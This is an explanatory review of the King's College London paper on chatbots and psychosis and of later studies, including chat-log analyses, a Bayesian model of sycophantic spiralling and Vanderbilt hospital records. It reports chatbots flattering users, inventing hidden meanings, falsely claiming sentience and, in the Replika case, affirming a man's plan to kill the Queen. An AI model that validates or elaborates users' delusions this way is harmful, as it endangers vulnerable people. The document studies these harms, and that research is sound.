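# "Delusions by design?": the King's College London paper on chatbots and psychosis, and the evidence since

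## What the paper did and what it claimed

*Delusions by design* is a paper about people who developed delusions while using AI chatbots heavily. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and Thomas Pollak, a lecturer there, wrote it with ten colleagues. They posted it in July 2025 on PsyArXiv, a site where researchers share papers before peer review, and published a revised version in The Lancet Psychiatry in March 2026. By then, newspapers were using "AI psychosis" for psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use. The term is not a diagnosis, and the authors later replaced it with "AI-associated delusions".

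### Psychosis, delusions and chatbots

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. Its main signs are delusions, hallucinations (hearing or seeing things that are not there) and disordered thinking, which other people notice as speech they cannot follow. A delusion is a false belief that a person holds despite contrary evidence and that the person's culture does not share. Some people have a single short episode, while others have a lasting illness such as schizophrenia. First-episode psychosis is the first time a person becomes psychotic, whatever the cause. De novo psychosis is a narrower term for psychosis in a person with no earlier illness and no known vulnerability to it. Much of the argument about chatbots depends on the difference between those two terms.

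ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. Developers then tune the models towards replies that people rate well, and people like agreement. The resulting tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of accuracy is usually called sycophancy.

For more than a century, according to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, people with psychosis have incorporated the technology of their day into their delusions and auditory hallucinations. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* lists familiar delusions about radios that listen in on conversations, satellites that spy, and implanted chips that track a person's every move. Higgins and colleagues, whom Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) quote in *Characterizing the spiral*, suggest that people "may invoke contemporary technology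 to explain what they are unable to comprehend".

A chatbot can play the same role in a delusion as the radio did. In an example from McGill University, someone might believe that a foreign intelligence agency controls ChatGPT and uses it to spy on them. But unlike a radio, a chatbot replies to the person who fears it, at any hour and for as long as they keep typing. Morrin and his co-authors built their paper on that difference. They wrote that people used to have delusions about machines and are now starting to have delusions that "happen with them".

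The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard had raised the possibility two years earlier. He had tried ChatGPT himself, and his "gut feeling", he says in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, was that it could be risky for people prone to delusions. The reasons he gave in his August 2023 editorial were that the exchanges seem very real and that few users understand how the technology works, which leaves room for paranoia. He had no cases to support this hypothesis until 2025. In July of that year, two weeks after the King's preprint first appeared, a journal received his follow-up, Østergaard (2025), *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions*, subtitled "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases". Østergaard told his university that he was "quite certain" of a causal link, but that his opinion was "quite uninteresting" until somebody tested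 it.

### How the authors worked

The preprint is a perspective piece, in which authors argue for a view and propose a framework without reporting an experiment. The twelve authors come from King's, the South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust, Durham University, the City University of New York and Tufts University. One belongs to the Lived Experience Advisory Board at King's, which involves people who have had mental illness in research. Morrin's King's College London staff page, *Hamilton Morrin*, lists a project on AI-associated mental health harms that he leads with a grant from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

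*Delusions by design?* takes its evidence from 17 cases described in detail in news articles from April to June 2025, according to Sapatkin's *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (2025), the fullest press account of the preprint. Morrin and a colleague had noticed chatbots validating the delusions of their own patients, which led Morrin to review the media reports, according to a Guardian report excerpted in Slashdot's *New Study Raises Concerns About AI Chatbots Fueling Delusional Thinking*. But the 17 cases come from the journalists' reporting, and the authors examined none of the people involved. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), a study that tested chatbots with simulated conversations, cites the cases with the warning that they "are not clinically-validated case reports".

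That limits what anyone can conclude from them. A newspaper story usually includes the family's recollections and sometimes passages from the chats. It seldom includes a psychiatric history, a drug test or a record of the person's sleep in the preceding weeks, all of which a psychiatrist would want before naming a cause. Reporters also pick striking stories, so seventeen of them can show what forms the problem takes but not how common it is.

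### The cases

Morrin and colleagues found three themes. In one, people believed they were having a spiritual awakening, were on a messianic mission or had uncovered a hidden truth about reality. Rolling Stone reported on a teacher whose long-time partner came to see ChatGPT as a divine mentor. In PsyPost's retelling, the chatbot called him names such as "spiral starchild" and "river walker", and urged him to outgrow his human relationships. The Guardian reported similar mystical language in many of the cases. Some replies implied that a cosmic being was speaking through the chatbot.

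Other people came to believe that the AI was sentient or a god. Rolling Stone interviewed people whose spouses were convinced that the chatbot was alive, or that they had given it life as its "spark bearer". A single person could easily fit both this description and the spiritual one.

The remaining theme is romantic or emotional attachment, in which the user mistakes the model's imitation of human conversation for real love. A later study of chat logs, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), gives a clear example involving someone who is not one of the 17. This user was writing a screenplay with a chatbot's help, grew strongly attached to a recurring character, and had the chatbot play the part. The user developed romantic feelings after the chatbot wrote love letters.

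The screenplay writer also took the route that Morrin and colleagues describe, from "benign practical use to a pathological and/or consuming fixation". In their account, a person starts with everyday tasks, comes to trust the chatbot, and moves on to personal, emotional or philosophical questions. They suggest that the model's tendency to validate and hold attention then starts a "slippery slope": salient themes grow, the person engages more, and the themes grow further. One man in the news reports, Torres, was spending up to 16 hours a day talking to the chatbot before he realised that something was wrong. Morrin and colleagues add that because each step is small, plainly delusional content can get past safety mechanisms that it would have triggered if it had arrived all at once. The journal version turns this course into a model with three stages. The user first engages with the chatbot,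 then goes through "epistemic drift", in which their beliefs gradually move away from what other people would accept as real, and finally changes their behaviour.

The authors saw this pattern in "some of these cases" and do not offer it as a rule. It also comes from accounts given by relatives who already knew how things had ended. A person might ask a chatbot more and more personal questions because they were already becoming unwell, and from outside this would look much like a case in which the questions came first.

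Morrin told Scientific American that the people in the 17 cases plainly seemed to hold delusional beliefs, but he saw no sign of the hallucinations or disordered thinking that would suggest a longer-lasting illness such as schizophrenia. If this holds up, it would set these cases apart from the illness most people associate with the word psychosis. But news reports are weak evidence that these symptoms were absent. A psychiatrist would ask about hallucinations, while a reporter may not have, and reporters may leave out disordered speech because delusions make a better story.

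### The claim

The authors hedge the central claim of their abstract. They write that "agential AI", their term for systems that interact with people as if they were agents, "may mirror, validate or amplify delusional or grandiose content", particularly in people "already vulnerable to psychosis". They attribute this "in part" to the models' "design to maximise engagement and affirmation". They also write that it is "not clear" whether such interactions "have resulted or can result in" de novo psychosis in people with no prior vulnerability.

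The abstract also says that chatbots may contribute to the "onset or exacerbation" of psychotic symptoms, which is compatible with what the paper says about de novo psychosis. Someone with an inherited risk who has never been ill might have a first psychotic episode during months of heavy chatbot use, and that would count as onset but not as de novo psychosis. The authors concede that they could not tell which of the 17 people had risk factors beforehand, so the cases cannot show whether chatbots can cause de novo psychosis.

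The phrase "by design" in the title refers to the charge that developers built systems to please people and keep them talking, and that this has a harmful side effect for some users. The abstract contains no accusation that any company wanted deluded customers.

The authors also thought that a chatbot might help some people with psychosis, as a "benign and predictable conversational anchor". Someone who hears threatening voices might talk to an AI assistant instead of mentally rehearsing arguments with a persecutor. They proposed safeguards, including instructions that patients write while well, and called for urgent trials. They expected more cases, since ChatGPT alone had 5.24 billion visits in May 2025.

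### The versions

The text has a somewhat tangled history, and people who cite "the King's paper" do not always mean the same document.

| Version | Date | Title | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | July 2025, with revisions into August | *Delusions by design?* | 17, from news articles |
| Lancet Psychiatry article | March 2026 | *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models* | 20, from media reports |
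| Conference abstract | July 2026 | *Delusions by design?* | about 15, from case reports and media accounts |

*Delusions by design* first appeared online on 10 July 2025 and went through at least six versions. The third and sixth versions have identically worded abstracts. As of December, the paper had last been edited on 22 August.

The Lancet Psychiatry article by Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues has the same twelve authors as the preprint and a new title that drops "by design" and "psychosis". It is a Personal View, the journal's name for an opinion article, and Augustin and colleagues say it is based on 20 media-reported cases. The Guardian and a Slashdot reader quoted parts of its abstract, and the wording there differs slightly from the preprint's. "Emerging, and rapidly accumulating, evidence" became "emerging evidence", and "may mirror, validate or amplify" became "might validate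 or amplify". "Potential harms and therapeutic possibilities" became "emerging risks, possible mechanisms of delusion co-creation, and safeguarding strategies". The proposed "AI-integrated care" became "AI-informed care", and the phrase about users already vulnerable to psychosis stayed.

Morrin told the Guardian that "AI-associated delusions" was "perhaps a more agnostic term". It is not perfectly agnostic about the chatbot's role, because *Playing with the dials of belief*, an August 2026 article by Morrin and his co-authors, defines such delusions as ones that the person and the AI construct together.

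The conference abstract by Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) went back to the original title and gave the number of cases as "n≈15". Its conclusion is firmer than the preprint's. The authors had written in the preprint that the emergence of de novo psychosis was "not clear", but in the abstract they wrote that current evidence indicates "reinforcement of delusional beliefs rather than induction of de novo schizophrenia". Schizophrenia is a narrower category than psychosis, so this conclusion leaves open whether a chatbot could set off a shorter or milder psychotic episode in a person with no known vulnerability.

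The three themes have remained in every version, and other researchers have adopted them. The dependence on journalism has also persisted. In August 2026, *An Echo Chamber of One* still described understanding of the phenomenon as "largely driven by anecdotal media-reported cases" and individual case reports.

### The first press coverage

The Independent's *ChatGPT is fuelling psychosis, doctors warn* shows how quickly the preprint's hedges were dropped. In the preprint's full title, everyday AIs "might be fuelling psychosis", but the headline left out "might be". The article opened by saying that chatbots "are pushing people towards psychosis", which the authors had not written. They had described "a growing concern" that chatbots may blur the boundaries of reality, and the newspaper changed this to growing evidence that they do. The article also left out the admission about de novo psychosis.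 Further down, it did quote Pollak's remark that psychiatric disorders "rarely appear out of nowhere" and that chatbot use could be a "precipitating factor", which gave readers who got that far a fair idea of what the authors thought.

The technology site Futurism said the authors worried about "an otherwise healthy person falling into AI-induced mania", a possibility their abstract leaves open. In a later Futurism piece, Landymore wrote that the researchers had "found" a slippery slope arising from the AI's "ruthless drive to maximize engagement", but the passage in the preprint begins "It is likely".

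Other journalists kept closer to the evidence. TIME (2025) wrote on 5 August that long chatbot use "may trigger or amplify psychotic symptoms in some people", and Scientific American said there was not yet enough research to decide whether these delusions were new or an old tendency in a new form.

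## The case that chatbot design strengthens delusions

In the preprint and later articles that build on it, Morrin and his co-authors argue that several ordinary chatbot features can together strengthen delusions during a long conversation. Most of these features are useful to most people.

### From everyday help to a shared belief

Chatbots are tuned to give replies that people rate well, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, told Scientific American that "models get rewarded for aligning with responses that people like", and considers agreeableness the main design feature behind these delusions. Morrin and colleagues blame the pursuit of engagement as well as affirmation. The claim about affirmation is easier to support, because training on ratings favours affirming replies whether or not anyone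 at the company wants them. The claim about engagement is open to dispute, since companies often say that they do not optimise for time spent with their products, as Jared Moore and colleagues note in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*.

Everyday use then builds trust. Someone who gets good help with a spreadsheet has reason to think the chatbot is competent. *Playing with the dials of belief* cites research that found people take more advice from an AI they consider intelligent, and an experiment in which longer answers made people more confident even when the extra text was no more accurate. People carry this trust into personal and philosophical conversations. But a wrong answer about the purpose of someone's life may never cause the visible trouble that a wrong spreadsheet formula soon does.

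At this point the chatbot affirms what the person says and adds to it. Sapatkin reports a passage in which Morrin and colleagues wrote that a model, by default, interprets a muddled message charitably and replies fluently without asking what it means. This can make disordered thinking look coherent. The additions may matter more. Augustin and colleagues describe a press report about a man who asked ChatGPT to scan a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. The chatbot replied "Great eye" and added specifics to his suspicion, purporting to find references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil.

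Those findings then shape later replies, because a model generates each reply from the conversation so far. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) treats this accumulated context as a separate mechanism, since the delusions often develop over hundreds or thousands of exchanges. Memory features can carry a theme from one conversation into the next. In *Playing with the dials of belief*, Morrin and his co-authors treat a chatbot's replies as testimony, meaning information that seems to come from somebody. Testimony changes a person's beliefs more when they consider its source reliable. The authors propose that memory, a stable persona and personalisation make the chatbot seem more reliable, so that the same sentence shifts belief further in the third month than on the first day.

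A friend who heard the same theory every night would get tired or irritated, or change the subject, but a chatbot keeps replying. Augustin and colleagues cite a media report of a 47-year-old man with no previous mental illness who spent more than 300 hours in conversations like this with a chatbot.

Some people may be more susceptible because they attribute intentions to others too readily. Psychologists call this "overmentalising", and studies have linked it to delusions. Brain imaging of people with paranoia also points to overactivity in how they detect intention. Chatbots could trigger this tendency because they write in the first person, recall details and seem to have moods. People with psychosis also tend to reach conclusions on little evidence, and a chatbot can supply some evidence for almost any belief. This explanation is plausible, but the research on overmentalising comes from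 people who were already ill. For users who were previously healthy, Augustin and colleagues think ordinary biases may explain more, such as a preference for evidence that supports what we already believe.

### Delusions formed "with" a machine

Morrin and colleagues write of delusions that happen "with" machines, meaning that the machine supplies some of the content. The person offers an idea, the chatbot extends it, and the person builds on the extension.

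*Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) gives this a philosophical basis. Some philosophers hold that thinking can extend beyond the brain into the tools a person relies on. Their standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook instead of his memory for a museum's address. A chatbot can serve as a notebook, but it also answers like a person. When a couple reminisce, each adds details and confirms the other's account of what happened. A chatbot appears to give this kind of confirmation, which a notebook cannot.

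Osler's main case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle in December 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had spent weeks discussing the plan with "Sarai", a companion on the Replika app. When he said he was a trained assassin, the chatbot assured him that he was "well trained" and that the plan was viable. The case is good evidence that a chatbot can support a delusion, but Chail had diagnosed delusions and hallucinations, so it is poor evidence that a chatbot can create one.

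Several writers compare this process to *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which two people share a delusion. Augustin and colleagues accept the comparison only as a metaphor, because in the classic condition a dominant partner passes a fully formed delusion to someone else, and a chatbot has no beliefs to pass on. They find it apt because the two parties drift away from reality together with nobody there to object.

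### The amplification spiral

In June 2026 Augustin, Pollak and Morrin tried to separate the different things people call sycophancy. Their "amplification spiral", a phrase they take from people who have experienced it, has three components.

They call the first component linguistic alignment, meaning that the model copies the user's vocabulary, sentence structure and length. In one reported case, a man who believed that Google's Gemini was his romantic partner wrote in a panic that he could not reach her. The chatbot, whose replies were usually long, answered in the same clipped style: "You have reached me. I am right here." In a study of 1,319 conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model adjusted strongly to the user's first message, and users converged on the model's style more gradually. A chatbot could copy someone's style while still telling them that they were wrong.

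Hyperpersonalised generation is their term for new content made from the user's own ideas and history, as with the receipt. They use sycophancy more narrowly, to mean only the habit of validating users and failing to challenge them. The distinction matters in practice because a developer might train a model to stop praising people's theories and end up with one that still elaborates on them at length.

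"Delusions by design?" rightly calls the spiral a hypothesis. Researchers have observed each of its three components separately, but nobody has shown that they combine to produce delusions, or that closer mirroring makes a delusion more likely. The paper also says that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. The spiral also doesn't explain why most heavy users stay well.

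### What the chat logs contain

The best direct view of these conversations comes from an analysis that Moore and colleagues published in March 2026. It covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from the chat logs of 19 people. After reading samples, the researchers drew up 28 codes, each describing something a message might do, such as claim that the chatbot is sentient. They then used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to score from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted each message, with the three previous messages as context. For most codes, a score of at least seven counted as a match.

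More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed sycophancy (more than 80% according to the paper's introduction), and more than 45% of all messages, from users and chatbots together, showed signs of delusion. Both categories are broad. A reply counts as sycophantic if it merely sums up what the user has said, which a good therapist also does, and 36.3% of chatbot messages did this. More worryingly, the chatbots ascribed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". The delusional category includes talk of awakening and treating the chatbot as a person. On a narrower count, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking.

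Even these figures are probably too high. The researchers checked 560 of Gemini's decisions against their own, half of them on messages picked at random. In that half, Gemini applied a code 49 times, but a majority of the human raters did so only 25 times.

The breadth of the sycophancy category also limits the logs as evidence for the amplification spiral, which Augustin and colleagues cite the study to support. Because the category combines summaries, praise and claims of cosmic importance, it cannot distinguish between mirroring, elaboration and agreement.

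After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. It was more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Moore and colleagues controlled for how far into the conversation each message came, but they could not control for how captivated the user already was. A captivated user would both keep talking and draw out affectionate replies. There is some evidence of this in the logs, where the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest in the three messages after a user had done so.

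In other logs the chatbot contributed more. One user asked for mind-blowing insights into reality, and the chatbot offered a new physics framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the two then developed together. Another user cited articles and the opinions of acquaintances as evidence that AI was not sentient. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress.

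The way the researchers found these 19 people limits what the study can show. Some answered a survey for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. Others came through the Human Line Project, an organisation for people with such experiences, and journalists referred a few. The researchers then excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The study therefore cannot show how common such conversations are. It also has no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. Those users may have received just as much flattery, in which case flattery alone would not explain who becomes deluded. The researchers had no official diagnoses, and 81% of the chats whose model they could identify were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since superseded.

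A much larger study gives some idea of frequency. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in January 2026, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's view of reality, their values or their actions. According to Augustin and colleagues, severe distortion of reality, which includes a chatbot confirming a delusion, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Sycophantic validation was the main way this happened, followed by false precision, in which the chatbot gives specific answers to questions that nobody can answer. Users often came back for more validation and rarely asked the chatbot to test whether a belief was true.

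One in a thousand would be at most 1,500 conversations in this sample, but hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so the total could be large. However, the study counted conversations that could distort users' beliefs and did not follow the users to see whether they did. One person in a long delusional spiral could also account for many of these conversations.

### How an ideal reasoner can spiral

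Flattery and delusion occur together in chat logs. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of a user and a chatbot to test whether flattery alone could produce false beliefs. An ideal Bayesian is someone who revises beliefs by the rules of probability without making mistakes.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that they have made a great discovery, which is odds of 1 to 99. A chatbot makes a supporting remark, and the person judges that such a remark is twice as likely if the idea is true as if it is false. Under the rules of probability, the odds double to 2 to 99. After five such remarks they are 32 to 99, or about 24%. After ten they are 1,024 to 99, or about 91%.

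The person's arithmetic is correct, but one assumption is wrong. If the chatbot would have made the same remarks about a worthless idea, those remarks are not evidence for the idea, and the person's confidence in it should have stayed at 1%.

The illustration takes the ten remarks as given, and Chandra and colleagues add an account of how such a run of support arises. Their user starts out giving each of two claims a 50% chance of being true, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In each round she voices one of the views, and the more she believes a view, the more often she voices it. The chatbot then looks at two facts, each of which has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the view she has just voiced, and invents it if necessary. She assumes the reply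 is impartial, updates her belief correctly on that assumption, and speaks again.

The sycophantic chatbot isn't programmed to promote any particular view. But if chance moves the simulated user slightly towards the false view, she voices it more often, hears more support for it and moves further. The researchers counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if she became at least 99% sure of the false claim within 100 rounds. With their settings, each fact shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5, so she has to hear twelve more misleading facts than correct ones. Spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. They happened in half of the 10,000 simulated conversations when every reply was sycophantic, and even one sycophantic reply in ten raised the rate significantly. A chatbot that invented facts at random, ignoring what she had said, caused fewer spirals than a sycophantic one at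 every level, so the extra harm came from fitting replies to what she said.

Banning false statements reduced the spirals but didn't end them, because a chatbot limited to true facts can still choose which ones to report. Even if vaccines are safe, some true facts seem to suggest otherwise, such as a child's severe allergic reaction. Under the model's settings, a fact picked at random supports the false view 40% of the time. A chatbot choosing between two facts will have at least one that does 64% of the time.

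The researchers then warned the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic but did not say how often, so she had to estimate this from its replies. Spirals became much rarer. They were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, because she could not tell which agreeable replies were informative. Above that range, the flattery was so obvious that she learned to discount it. Oddly, combining the two remedies worked less well than the warning alone. A warned user was more likely to spiral with the truthful sycophant than with the one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to spot than fabrications. Economists have similarly shown that a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even when the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

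Two real users also came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them: Eugene Torres, the man who was talking to ChatGPT for up to 16 hours a day, and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery. Chandra and colleagues report that both kept spiralling.

The model is good evidence that sycophancy can mislead a careful person, not just a foolish one. It is weaker as an account of delusion. The simulated user talks to nobody else and starts undecided, whereas most people start out almost certain that they are not a prophet. Simulated users who began by leaning towards the truth spiralled less often. More importantly, the model does not explain why people with delusions hold on to false beliefs that an ideal reasoner would give up after receiving enough good evidence from a reliable source.

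### Experiments on certainty

According to Augustin and colleagues, experiments by Rathje and colleagues gave preliminary evidence that sycophantic replies make people more certain of their beliefs and strengthen their preference for agreeable evidence. In other experiments, Glickman and Sharot found that interacting with AI amplified people's errors of judgement and perception more than interacting with other people did, and that small errors could grow with repetition. Dubois and colleagues found that models are more sycophantic when a user states a belief with greater certainty and in the first person. A user who becomes more certain because a chatbot agrees may therefore get more agreement.

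These results support a step in the mechanism Morrin and colleagues proposed. They do not extend to delusions, which no experiment could ethically try to induce. Becoming surer of an opinion is common and usually harmless, and no one knows how often it leads to anything worse.

Other experiments have used long conversations to weaken false beliefs. In randomised trials cited in *Playing with the dials of belief*, people who discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot over several turns believed it less afterwards. The effect lasted and was larger than that of a single fact-check. Those chatbots had instructions to argue against the belief, so what developers train a chatbot to do in a long conversation is easier to blame for strengthening delusions than the length itself.

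## The case that chatbots mostly worsen existing illness

Sceptics can accept most of this mechanism and still doubt that chatbots make healthy people psychotic. They think the people in the news reports were usually already ill or becoming ill, and that the chatbot gave them a subject for their delusions or made their illness worse.

### An old illness with a new subject

Sceptics note that people have long had delusions about radios, satellites and implants. In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, Carlbring and Andersson (2025) call AI psychosis "a contemporary presentation of familiar psychopathology". If they are right, some people with delusions about chatbots would have become deluded anyway, about a television or a neighbour instead.

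John Torous, a psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, says in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* that he expected a wave of patients when he read about AI psychosis, but none came. He points out that the people in press reports have often stayed up all night and stopped seeing friends, which can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. A psychiatrist quoted in University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* had not treated anyone whose psychosis was triggered by a chatbot either, though he had heard of such cases.

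*An Echo Chamber of One* points out that doctors as well as journalists favour striking cases. Nobody has good figures on people who use chatbots as intensively as the people in those cases and come to no harm.

Morrin and his co-authors reply with their paper's central point, that a chatbot responds to the user, whereas radio, television and even a social media feed run mostly one way. The sceptics largely agree. Carlbring and Andersson write that interactivity "potentially changes the risk profile", and Torous says he can convincingly tell a patient that the television is not talking to them, but AI "really does talk to you". The reply counters the claim that nothing has changed, but it doesn't show who is at risk, because chatbots could still do nearly all their harm to people who were already unwell.

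### Four roles for a chatbot

Torous thinks the label "AI psychosis" now covers any case that involves AI at all. He, the computer scientist Matthew Flathers and the patient adviser Spencer Roux proposed sorting cases by what the chatbot did.

As a *catalyst*, the chatbot triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness. Torous calls this the truest form of AI psychosis and believes it is very rare. As an *amplifier*, it worsens symptoms in someone who already has them. His example is a patient who is managing an illness well until a fake romance with a chatbot keeps them awake every night. As a *coauthor*, it helps build a story over many exchanges that leads the user towards risky acts, as Replika did with Jaswant Singh Chail before he went to Windsor Castle. As an *object*, it is what the delusion is about. Someone developing schizophrenia might believe that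 a chatbot has supernatural powers, but the illness would probably keep developing without the chatbot.

The roles can overlap. Chail had delusions and hallucinations, so "amplifier" would fit him too. The catalyst role is much harder to establish than the others, because that requires knowing what would have happened without the chatbot. Still, the typology separates questions that the popular label combines, and researchers have now applied it to hospital records.

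### What the Vanderbilt records show

Unlike Torous, clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee had noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI. Zachary Bergson, Julia Sheffield and colleagues sought to count these patients by searching the hospital's records of 215,712 people who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. They published the results in JAMA Psychiatry in October 2026.

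The researchers searched for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", then discarded records that were unrelated to AI or whose main diagnosis did not include psychosis. That left 73 patients. Three raters read the notes and divided the patients into three groups.

| Group | Patients | In a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis: chatbot use made symptoms worse | 28 | 61% |
| Neutral use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 18% |
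| Delusions about AI, with no record of chatbot use | 28 | 29% |

The 28 patients with AI psychosis were 0.013% of everyone treated, or about 1 in 7,700. At that rate, a psychiatrist with a thousand patients would have about a one in eight chance of seeing even one case. The rate must be higher in a clinic that specialises in psychosis, but a few extra patients would hardly seem like a wave. Torous's experience is therefore compatible with Vanderbilt's.

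The chatbot was an amplifier in 18 of the 28 cases (64%), the object of the delusion in six and a catalyst in three. Лищук (2026), in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*, a Russian news report on the study, classifies the chatbot as a coauthor in the remaining case, while Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, a Korean blog post, lists that case as unclassified.

Amplifiers outnumber catalysts six to one, but this supports the sceptics less than it seems to, because many of the patients had no history of psychosis. Of the 28 patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode and only 11 had been psychotic before, so at least seven of the 18 amplifier cases must have been first episodes. Torous reserves the amplifier role for patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions, but the Vanderbilt raters evidently also used it for symptoms that had only just begun.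 In these cases, the "existing illness" may have been a few weeks of odd ideas that no doctor knew about.

This makes the finding less reassuring. People in early psychosis may still doubt their strange ideas, and a chatbot that confirms those ideas could do a lot of damage at that stage. Sheffield told Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that such patients are vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about what they are starting to experience. It is also hard to judge whether the chatbot was an amplifier or a catalyst in these cases. A rater has to know whether the first delusional idea came before or after the long conversations, and often cannot tell from a note written on admission.

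The high share of first episodes may be partly an artefact. Lee points out that doctors interview first-episode patients for longer, so their notes are more likely to mention chatbot use. The groups are also small, and the researchers compared them on several characteristics, which makes it more likely that one difference arose by chance. The difference from the neutral group is fairly robust (p = 0.006, meaning a gap this large would be very unlikely if the groups did not really differ), but the difference from patients with delusions about AI is weaker (p = 0.03).

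The groups did not differ significantly in earlier psychiatric admissions, prescriptions or suicide attempts, possibly because many first-episode patients had already been treated for something else, such as depression. A first psychotic episode is not proof that a person was previously in good health.

### Did GPT-4o make the difference?

Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers linked the timing to that model's known sycophancy. The months after the release made up about 57% of the period they searched, so if the cases had been spread evenly, about 16 would have fallen in those months rather than 24.

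The timing fits the sycophancy account but is weak evidence for it. Far more people were using chatbots by the end of the period than at the start, and press coverage from spring 2025 gave clinicians a reason to ask about chatbot use and record the answer. Either change would produce a cluster of late cases even if GPT-4o had not been sycophantic. Some cases also may not have involved OpenAI's models. In *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the study's preprint, "ChatGPT" was the matching search term for only 53.6% of the patients with AI psychosis. To blame a particular model, researchers would need to know how many cases occurred per user of each model.

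### Why the count is probably too low

A patient was counted among the 28 only if they reached Vanderbilt, they or a relative mentioned a chatbot, and a clinician recorded it in words that the search would catch. Clinicians do not yet routinely ask about chatbots, so some of the 28 people who had delusions about AI but no record of chatbot use may well have been using one.

The figure of 0.013% for Vanderbilt's patients could also be too high. The raters judged from notes whether a chatbot had made someone worse, using categories that nobody has clinically validated, and they may sometimes have mistaken a symptom for a cause. But these mistakes could only affect patients the search had found, and it could have missed any number of others who were never asked about chatbots. The true figure is therefore more likely to be higher than lower.

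That figure also doesn't measure the risk of using a chatbot, because the 215,712 patients include people who have never used one and exclude anyone who became deluded but did not seek care there. Lee reports that Sheffield has said the study cannot show whether AI use causes psychosis or worsens it.

OpenAI's estimate looks much larger. In October 2025, the company reported that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 of its 800 million users at the time. The estimate counts people whose conversations contain certain signs, so it would include someone with long-standing schizophrenia who describes their voices to ChatGPT, even if the chatbot had nothing to do with the illness and replied sensibly. It would also include someone with mania and no delusions. It doesn't measure whether these people were worse afterwards or compare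 them with people who don't use ChatGPT. *An Echo Chamber of One* adds that nobody outside the company has validated it. The estimate does show that a great many people who may be seriously unwell are talking to the chatbot, which is a reason to care how it answers them.

In a Danish study with a broader scope than Vanderbilt's, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the clinical notes of a large psychiatric service for any kind of harm from chatbot use. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences. The problems included delusions and eating disorders. A review of psychiatric patients is much better at finding existing illnesses that got worse than healthy people who fell ill, so the results are consistent with the sceptical view but don't test it.

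### Three patients

Case reports cannot provide rates, but the doctors who write them can check the medical details that press stories tend to omit.

In one case the chatbot clearly amplified mania that had already begun. A man in his thirties became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and ChatGPT then affirmed his "spiritual awakening" and gave him counterproductive medical advice.

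The patient in *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) is harder to classify. She was a 26-year-old medical professional who understood how language models work and had never been psychotic or manic. After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she began using GPT-4o and asked it, among other things, whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

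At first the chatbot told her it could not replace him and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible. But over another sleepless night she pressed it to "unlock" more, and it listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became convinced she could reach him, it wrote: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated, talking fast and believing that ChatGPT was testing her.

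She recovered within a week on an antipsychotic. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped it and restarted the stimulant she took for ADHD. She also went back to ChatGPT, now running on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling, she again believed she was in contact with her brother and returned to hospital.

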